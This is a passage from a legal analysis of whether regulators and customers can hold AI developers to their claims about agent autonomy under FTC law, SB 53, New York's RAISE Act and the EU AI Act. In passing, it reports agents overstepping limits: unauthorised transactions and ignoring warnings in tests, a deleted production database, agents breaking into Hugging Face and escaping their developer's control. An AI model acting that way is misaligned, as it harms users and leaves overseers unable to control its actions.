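An old case about television antennas is relevant to the two borderline phrases. The seller called its antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. OpenAI's boast about intelligence appeared with a table of benchmark results, which could likewise make the boast look like a finding. But the same table showed Astra behind three Claude models on one index, so a careful reader could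 see that the boast was doubtful. I expect the FTC would not challenge it.

### How much evidence must a developer have?

An advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. Under a policy attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC treats the lack of a "reasonable basis" as a violation in itself, so it doesn't have to prove the claim was false. If later evidence shows the claim was true, the FTC may decide not to sue, but the company still broke the law by making the claim before it had a reasonable basis.

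What counts as a reasonable basis depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would consider enough. For agents, some of these factors favor requiring more evidence and others favor requiring less. PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence about safety. But a week-long test is expensive, and a developer would need many of them to calculate a useful success rate.

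A company that advertises its evidence must have at least as much as it claims. Anthropic says its testing showed Fable 5.2 can run ambiguous engineering work for days, so it needs tests that involved ambiguous engineering work and lasted for days. One successful run might be enough to show that the model "can" do this, but not if buyers reasonably took the claim to mean that the model usually succeeds.

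The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for claims about AI performance are still developing. No rule specifies how many tasks a developer must test an agent on before calling it reliable.

### The closest cases so far

In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to finalise an order against DoNotPay, which sold an online legal service (FTC, 2025). Air AI sold software that talked to customers by phone. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggests that the complaint against Air AI may have been the first consumer protection case over the marketing of AI agents. The FTC announced a settlement with Air AI in March 2026. Its complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, dates from August 2025 (*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*).

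| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could substitute for a human one | The company never tested whether it worked as well as a lawyer, and hired no lawyers to check it | $193,000, a notice to subscribers, and no such claims without evidence |
| Air AI | Its agent could replace sales staff and "autonomously take actions" in over 5,000 applications | It often couldn't place calls or schedule appointments, and customers had to script every answer | A largely suspended $18 million judgment, with $50,000 to pay, and a ban on selling business opportunities |
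| Workado | Its detector was 98% accurate | Published tests showed that the underlying model caught only 53.2% of AI-written text outside academic writing | No payment, a notice to customers, and no claims about effectiveness without evidence |

Air AI's advertising is close to that of the leading developers. It promised thousands of connected applications, as OpenAI does for dots, and an employee who needed no training or management. But the FTC said Air AI's product was nearly impossible to use, whereas OpenAI can cite thousands of tests in which Astra did what it was supposed to. The case was also about much more than autonomy, because Air AI had promised buyers large earnings and refunds, and some reportedly lost as much as $250,000.

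Other recent cases follow the same pattern. DLA Piper (2026) describes a complaint that Growth Cave misrepresented its "AI software". Everything-PR reports that the whole scheme, which also involved credit repair, cost consumers nearly $50 million. According to Forkast, CMG Media agreed in May 2026 to pay $930,000 over a fictitious "Active Listening" tool. Seven of the twelve cases that DLA Piper counted between 2024 and August 2025 involved sellers of business opportunities or coaching.

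The targets were mostly small firms whose products hardly worked or didn't exist. None of the cases establishes what happens when a product works well most of the time but its developer exaggerates how far customers can rely on it. The order against Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, comes a little closer to that situation. Everything-PR reports that the order bars unsupported claims about false alarm rates and labour costs, and that some schools got 60 days to cancel their contracts. An agent developer that promises to save a customer staff time is making a similar claim.

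### Could the FTC use a system card against its author?

Workado, for example, used a model built by students in Norway and hadn't tested it on the marketing copy that its customers wanted to check. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text. The FTC read the rest of those results and found that the model's best accuracy on other kinds of writing was 74.5%, and that it missed almost half of the AI-written text.

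The lesson applies most directly to companies that build agents on another developer's model. If such a company advertises an agent as safe to leave alone and relies on the model developer's system card, the FTC can ask whether the tests in that card covered the company's own harness and the work its customers do.

A system card is even better evidence against the company that wrote it, because the company can't deny having known its contents. OpenAI promised that Astra "waits for your input on consequential decisions", but reported in the system card that Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the cases that tested for this. The promise is explicit and concerns safety, so the FTC would presume that it was material.

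OpenAI would have a reasonable defence. It designed the tests to provoke failures and ran them in simulated office software, while the promise was about Codex. Few buyers believe that any software works every time. The FTC would need evidence, perhaps from a survey, that buyers took "waits" to mean something close to "always waits". I think this is the strongest case against any of the launch claims examined here, but the FTC could easily lose it.

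The FTC might also treat the launch post for Astra as deceptive. In it, OpenAI included two results of 0% on respecting limits but left out the 19% rate of persisting after a warning. The FTC could argue that a buyer needed the third result to understand the first two. Because OpenAI published that result in the card, it would be harder to prove that the company meant to hide it, but the FTC doesn't have to prove intent.

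The GPT-5.3-Codex system card would be less useful to the FTC, because its finding on long-range autonomy wasn't about ordinary programming. Two finished games are a reasonable basis for saying the model can build games over several days. To challenge that claim as deceptive, the FTC would have to show that buyers expected typical results, and then find out how many other attempts failed.

System cards can also help developers substantiate their marketing claims. OpenAI promised "greater confidence in Astra's judgment", and it can support this with the test results in its card. A developer without a card would need other evidence.

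### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

A senior FTC official confirmed on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The official said that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the attack made the matter more urgent. The newspaper calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

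The FTC also planned to demand information from the nonprofit METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR sells no agents and is probably more useful as a witness than as a target. It has investigated incidents at both companies and has seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's review.

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to third-party organisations later and to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined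 to give details (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

The request for marketing materials matters most here because it would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The FTC could also use its powers to find out what the published documents leave out, such as how many prompts OpenAI sent while GPT-5.3-Codex built its games, or how many research projects like Anthropic's week of genomics failed. There is no public evidence that it has asked for this information. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) notes that the first reports identified no specific conduct under investigation, and an investigation is not an accusation. The investigation may well turn out to be mainly about security, with advertising as a side issue.

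The day before the FTC confirmed the investigation, executives of several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including "four layers of controls and audits". President Trump called the agreement "morally" binding, but Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce such promises, since a company that publicly commits to a safeguard and doesn't provide it may be deceiving people. The same argument could apply to a safety framework, though the FTC would have to show that customers cared about the promise. That would be easier to show for a promise about monitoring agents than for one about a threshold for AI research.

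### What Ferguson thinks about responsibility for agents

At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, arguing that when a tool does what somebody tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson sees describing agents as people as a way for companies to avoid liability. According to the Milwaukee Sun, he also suggested that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in security tests that lead to real hacks, and that the US should try existing laws before writing new ones.

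The comparison applies better to an agent that follows a bad instruction than to one that goes beyond what a good instruction allows. But a company that advertises its agent's judgement would struggle to persuade Ferguson that the agent, rather than the company, was at fault for a bad decision.

In 2024, when Ferguson was a commissioner, he had sounded much more protective of AI companies. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside.

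The two positions can be reconciled. Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the complaint had not alleged that Rytr supplied deceptive marketing materials or an inherently deceptive product, or had reason to know that a particular customer would break the law. An exaggerated claim about an agent is the developer's own statement about its product, and Ferguson has supported cases of that kind, including the one against DoNotPay. The Rytr decision would help a developer whose customer used an agent to commit fraud, but not one that misdescribed what the agent could do.

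### Small penalties, and what the states can add

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Its usual remedy is an order, such as the one in its *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Workado. Workado admitted nothing, but once the order was final, it could face civil penalties for each violation of the order. Refunds for customers have also been harder to get since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't obtain them through its quickest route to federal court. The FTC has stronger powers when a company breaks a specific rule, as Air AI allegedly did with the rules on telemarketing and business opportunities.

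The sums are trivial for a large developer. DoNotPay's $193,000 is less than OpenAI would receive in a month from 1,000 subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

An order's other terms could matter far more. The Workado order, described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. Within a day of making a claim, the company must also post a description of that evidence on the product's web page. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. If an agent developer under the same terms claimed that its agent works for days, customers would find the number of trials and the failure rate on the product page, without having to look for a system card.

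State attorneys general can act without the FTC under their own consumer protection laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation. California's allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counts each customer separately. On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi reports. That lawsuit isn't about autonomous agents, but if the states can show that OpenAI's public assurances about safety didn't match what it knew, they could use the same method on claims about autonomy.

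States can also join FTC cases. Mufarrige notes that 21 states and the District of Columbia joined its case against Uber over subscriptions, in which they are seeking civil penalties.

### Should the FTC bring such a case?

The best argument for treating an autonomy claim as deceptive is that customers can't discover an agent's reliability until it is too late. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC is reluctant to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them soon loses customers. An agent sold for a $20 subscription is cheap but hard to judge. A user can try it for a month without seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks, and that failure might be an irreversible payment. Exaggeration also hurts honest competitors. Google's engineers disclosed that they had rejected four of Argon's six proposals, but they gain nothing from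 this disclosure if a rival can advertise only its successes.

Mufarrige also says that people will adopt a new technology more readily if the government deals with deception, an argument the industry might accept.

One argument against enforcement is based on free speech. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal on slanted answers would violate the First Amendment because a developer's choices about what its model says are a form of editing. This is a serious objection to the proposal, but it hardly helps a company that misdescribes its product. The same article approves of the cases against DoNotPay and Workado.

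The FTC might also choose its targets for political reasons. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, approved the proposal on slanted answers after an executive order directed the agency to act. The firm adds that commissioners whom the president can remove at will are likely to follow his priorities. A developer could reasonably fear that the FTC would give more weight to its relations with the White House than to the content of its launch posts.

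The objection I find most persuasive is that enforcement could punish candour. If the FTC built its case on a system card, every developer's lawyers would want the next card to include fewer failure rates. California's frontier AI law gives developers a lot of freedom over what to test and how much detail to give. The FTC could reduce this risk by treating a clear disclosure beside the claim as a defence, and by starting with companies that advertise unsupervised agents but have published no tests of them. In those cases, it would only have to ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

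## Do frontier AI laws make developers answer for inconsistent statements?

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most capable models, mainly to prevent disasters, so they apply more to safety documents than to advertising. A developer could break these laws by understating a model's autonomy in a system card, but usually not by overstating it in a launch post. In the EU, however, an advertisement can change which rules apply to an agent.

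### What SB 53 requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A company can choose most of what it promises in its framework, but the law then requires it to keep those promises. It must explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and manages the danger from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who called this a low floor: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice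 and communicate honestly about it".

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The developer has to list the model's intended uses, but it does not have to report how often the model fails at them or needs help.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It isn't limited to safety documents, so a statement in a launch post or an executive's interview could violate it too.

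A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement isn't exempt. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

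Two other provisions could help the attorney general compare what a developer published with what it knew. Employees who assess the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. A developer may redact trade secrets from its published documents but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't avoid the subject entirely, because they must publish risk summaries. But they can say less in interviews and voluntary posts, where they have often been more candid than the law requires.

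### Why most launch claims fall outside the law

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
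- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore covers autonomy only in connection with enormous harm. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex could build games over several days and that Codex could do "nearly anything" professionals do on a computer. Neither claim concerns such harm, so if either had been false, customers might have wasted money, but OpenAI wouldn't have broken SB 53. Even the deletion of PocketOS's database caused far too little harm to meet the definition.

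The law does cover some sales claims. When Anthropic advertised "robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology" in Fable 5.2, it was describing how it manages catastrophic risk, so the claim must not be materially misleading. Altman's remark that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" also concerned a catastrophic risk, but an attorney general is unlikely to sue a company for overstating its model's dangers.

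### The legal case over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Under SB 53, this could involve two violations, failing to follow the framework and misleading the public about it. The table lists the arguments each side could make.

| Legal question | Argument against OpenAI | Argument for OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
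| Does SB 53 cover the Preparedness Framework? | OpenAI used it to decide which models needed which safeguards | OpenAI says it includes practices that go beyond the law |
| Did the framework require the safeguards? | The requirement doesn't mention long-range autonomy | The danger it addresses depends on long-range autonomy |
| Did OpenAI lack them? | It acknowledged that its monitoring wouldn't be enough for a Safeguards Report | Its internal use may not have been "large-scale" |
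| Did OpenAI mislead the public? | It wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards for a High rating | It disclosed the gap, and its reading of the rule, later in the card |
| Was its statement reasonable and in good faith? | It had no proper test for long-range autonomy | Its internal experts agreed, and Irregular's tests gave some support |

The attorney general would have a better case on the failure to follow the framework. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so OpenAI couldn't use it to excuse missing safeguards. The critics' reading of the framework is also the more natural one.

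OpenAI could still win. It could argue that it followed a reasonable interpretation of its own framework, and that nobody was harmed. Courts are often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule with an unclear meaning. A court may interpret an unclear contract term against the company that wrote it, but a framework isn't a contract, so that principle may not apply.

The argument that the company made a misleading statement is weaker, because a company trying to hide a violation would be unlikely to volunteer in the card that its reading of the rule was open to dispute.

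The launch post could be evidence on several of these questions, because California courts generally let an opponent use a company's own statements against it. The passages on how much OpenAI's teams relied on Codex are the most useful, because they help show whether the internal use was large-scale. The record TerminalBench score could also help show that OpenAI's safety determination was unreasonable, since OpenAI relied on that benchmark without setting a score that would change its conclusion. The claim about building games would help much less than the system card's results from long hacking runs.

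A similar complaint about a newer model might be harder to bring, because a court might treat the newer, less specific Frontier Governance Framework as OpenAI's only framework under the law. In that case, breaking a promise in the older Preparedness Framework might no longer be a violation by itself. That would give developers an incentive to move their most specific promises into documents they can't be penalised for ignoring.

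### What California's attorney general has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta has apparently announced no action on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. His office has concentrated on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It opened an investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta said his team was also looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

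On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases: California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. It doesn't list SB 53.

Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of every incident.

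OpenAI objects that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations remain unproven.

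Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws. SB 53 penalizes developers that break their frameworks, while the Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change its practices. Bonta wants such an order, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he doesn't need to connect a misleading statement to a disaster with 50 deaths or overcome SB 53's good-faith exception.

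The suit concerns exaggerated claims about how well a company controls its agents, not about what those agents can do for customers. But Bonta's method of comparing OpenAI's public assurances with its internal conduct would also work on a launch post.

Private groups are also trying to use the Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other organisations prepared a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups can't seek SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can collect. They also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult for groups that were not hacked.

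In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The following month the state enacted two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other bars unregistered auditors from conducting certain AI audits starting in 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Good auditors could check whether a company follows its framework before an accident happens. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the laws because it feared that California's standards would conflict with national and international ones.

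### New York's RAISE Act and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a revised version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

New York's revised law closely follows SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. New York also copied SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false statements among the rules for all frontier developers, including smaller ones.

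New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version of the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only the state can enforce the law, since it gives customers and competitors no right to sue, as IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes.

GPT-5.3-Codex came out almost 11 months before New York's Act takes effect, so the state can't use the Act to penalise OpenAI for that launch. If OpenAI repeated the conduct with a new model in 2027, it could face cases in both states. Neither law would cover an ordinary productivity claim unless the claim also misled people about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework.

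Congress could pass a law that overrides these state laws where they conflict with it, which is called federal pre-emption. SB 53 acknowledges this possibility. When Bonta sued in November, Congress was considering a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic but hadn't passed it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, and neither can the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September. A future federal law might override SB 53 but not the Unfair Competition Law, because that law applies to every kind of business.

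### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and the Act presumes that one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, could pose a systemic risk. The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broader, because it includes serious effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights without requiring a particular number of deaths.

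Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. They must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. A company that builds an agent can therefore ask the developer for information that isn't in the model's launch post.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but the public may get only a summary.

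The code asks developers to consider whether a model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods, so evidence from a launch post is relevant even if the post is about office work. If a developer advertised that its own tests showed a model working unaided for days, the AI Office could reasonably ask why the model report didn't discuss those tests. The developer could answer that the tests had little to do with any systemic risk, but it would have to give reasons.

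The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

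The Commission can also impose such a fine if a developer gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The AI Act has no similar ban for launch posts. But if the Commission asked how a developer had substantiated a claim about autonomy, the company would take a large risk by exaggerating in its answer.

### How an advertisement can make an agent high-risk

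The AI Act also has strict rules for high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants, decide whether people get credit or grade students. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider specifies in "instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements", as well as in the technical documentation. A company that sells an agent for a high-risk purpose therefore can't avoid the rules by naming a harmless one in its documentation.

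If a developer advertises that its office agent "finds and rejects unsuitable job applicants", the agent's intended purpose includes recruitment, even if its system card mentions only email and spreadsheets. But high autonomy alone doesn't make a system high-risk. An agent that buys brake pads for a bicycle shop without asking is very autonomous, but that task isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

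Autonomy matters when a system is used in one of the listed areas. A system used there may be exempt if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a decision that a person will make. A tool that sorts applications by date could qualify. A developer that advertised the same tool as deciding on its own whom to interview would undermine its claim to the exemption. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so many recruitment agents couldn't use it.

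Broad launch claims are harder to classify. OpenAI's phrase "built to handle everything" literally includes hiring and lending, but a regulator may decide that it is too vague to specify a purpose. OpenAI could also point to limits in its usage rules. If a customer then adapted dots to select job applicants, the customer might take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider.

A high-risk system must come with instructions that state how accurate it is, and its design must let people oversee it effectively. A provider that advertised a recruitment agent as needing no supervision would be encouraging customers to ignore the oversight the law requires. These requirements connect marketing with safety more directly than any other part of the Act, but they don't apply yet.

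The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

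### EU law on misleading advertising

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already restricts exaggerated claims by any business that sells to consumers in the EU, including sellers of agents. An advertisement whose statements are all true can still be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive an average consumer and affect a decision such as whether to buy. National authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims. As in the US, companies may exaggerate in ways that nobody would take literally.

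The directive specifically covers misleading information about the results a buyer can expect and about tests of the product. A regulator could use it against the selective test results in Astra's launch post, but would still have to show that leaving out the other results was likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

The directive doesn't protect businesses. A person who buys a dot to organise a family holiday is a consumer, but the owner of a bicycle shop who buys one to order stock isn't. The owner would have to rely on a separate EU directive on misleading advertising to businesses, or on national law. The gap is significant because companies are major buyers of agents and give them access to some of their most valuable systems.

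If authorities in several EU countries act together over a widespread violation of the consumer directive, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's annual revenue in those countries. Compensation for people injured by an agent falls mainly under product liability law.

### Which law applies to which mismatch?

| Mismatch | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Consumer protection law |
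| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing overstates autonomy | Only if it misleads people about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | It can make a system high-risk, but exaggeration isn't itself a violation | The best fit, if the claim is specific enough |
| A safety document understates autonomy | The best fit in the US, if the error is material and the company was unreasonable or acted in bad faith | Yes, if the risk assessment is inadequate or the company misleads the Commission | Difficult, because few buyers read safety documents |
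| The developer publishes nothing about an agent's safety | Only if the agent includes a new or substantially modified frontier model from that developer | Regulators can demand documents about the model, but the public may not see them | Only if the silence makes other claims misleading |

The laws are weakest when a company publishes nothing about an agent's safety. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, but a new harness may not count as a change to the model. When OpenAI launched dots on the existing Astra model, it may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to publish the appendix that reported the agent's mistakes about permissions. A company such as Perplexity that sells an agent running on another developer's model may have no reporting duty under SB 53 at all. In the EU, the AI Act gives sellers of shopping or email agents that aren't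 high-risk few duties to publish safety tests, even if the agents can spend their users' money without asking.

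## Could customers and injured people sue over autonomy claims?

Customers could sue a developer over an autonomy claim, but most have accepted terms that limit damages to roughly what they paid for the agent. Those terms don't bind people who never signed up, such as a bystander injured by an agent. No US court appears to have ruled on a customer's claim that an AI agent lost data, overspent or failed to work as advertised. The best guides are older law and the long dispute over Tesla's driver-assistance software.

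### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for whatever dots do on their behalf, including purchases. Customers must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions and messages. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly warns individual users that actions may not "operate as you intended" and tells them not to rely on those actions without independently confirming their accuracy.

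The table also draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the general US terms of Google (2026).

| Terms | Who checks the agent's work | Most the developer will pay | Where disputes go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, individuals | The user | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Arbitration, with no class actions |
| Anthropic, individuals | The user | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco |
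| Anthropic, businesses | The customer, who decides where human review is appropriate | 12 months' fees | Arbitration, with no class actions |
| Google, general terms | Depends on the terms of each service | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | Courts in Santa Clara County |

A ChatGPT Pro subscriber who pays $200 a month could therefore recover at most $2,400 from OpenAI, and someone who pays Anthropic $20 a month could recover at most $120. Both companies also exclude compensation for lost data. Google's general terms don't limit its liability for gross negligence. But for some business agents, Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising the agents and for everything they do.

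These terms don't match how the launch posts describe the products. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 "keeps itself honest on long runs", but a customer who independently confirmed three days of its work would lose much of the time the agent had saved. OpenAI markets dots as "built to handle everything", but its consumer terms forbid using output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or lend them money.

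The "as is" clauses are weak evidence that a developer doubts its own agent, because nearly all software companies use them to settle who pays for failures. The instructions to review an agent's work are more informative because they explain how to use the product. A launch post that advertises unsupervised work without mentioning them omits something a buyer would want to know.

### Warranty and misrepresentation

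Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states apply to sales of goods, a seller's factual statement or promise about a product becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". Puffery does not create a warranty. The buyer must also prove that the product didn't match the promise and that this caused a loss. Courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods, but ordinary contract law raises much the same questions.

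Such a case can depend on a single word. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 "can" run engineering work for days, so a buyer whose agent failed on the second day would struggle to prove a breach. OpenAI's statement that Astra "waits for your input on consequential decisions" is a better basis for a claim, because one large payment without approval would contradict it.

The "as is" clause may not protect the developer, because under the Code a general disclaimer can't cancel a specific promise that it contradicts. The bigger obstacle for the customer is the clause stating that the written terms are the parties' entire agreement. Courts often rely on such clauses to exclude promises made outside the contract, such as those in a launch post.

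OpenAI's business customers may have a way around this. In its May 2025 agreement with them, OpenAI warranted that its services would match the documentation in all material respects. A business with that warranty could rely on a manual that explained when the agent asks for approval, though probably not on a launch post. A newer version of the agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Its summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, still lists compulsory arbitration and a liability cap of 12 months' payments.

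A claim for misrepresentation is harder to prove but more dangerous to the developer. To prove fraud, a customer must show that the developer made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant customers to act on it. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. For negligent misrepresentation, the customer doesn't have to prove knowledge or indifference, only that the developer had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement. Both claims require reliance, and a customer who never saw the launch post can't have relied on it.

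A developer can't deny knowing what is in its own system card, so the card could provide the proof of knowledge that fraud cases often lack. The developer could still argue that customers weren't deceived because the card was available to them, but California courts don't usually excuse deliberate fraud just because the victim was careless.

Proof of fraud also removes most of the developer's contractual protection. California law, which governs the US terms of all three companies, doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed that this rule also bars contracts from capping damages for wilful injury. Proof of negligent misrepresentation is less likely to remove that protection, so a customer with a large loss has a strong reason to try to prove intent.

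### False advertising and competitors' lawsuits

Under California's false-advertising laws, a customer must show that the advertising was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer, and that they relied on it and lost money or property as a result. The customer doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to deceive anyone.

The FTC can win by showing that an advertiser had no evidence for a claim, but private claimants have to show more than that. In California, they must prove that the claim was false or misleading. A customer who suspected that Anthropic had never tested Fable 5.2 on ambiguous work lasting days would therefore need evidence that the model couldn't do such work.

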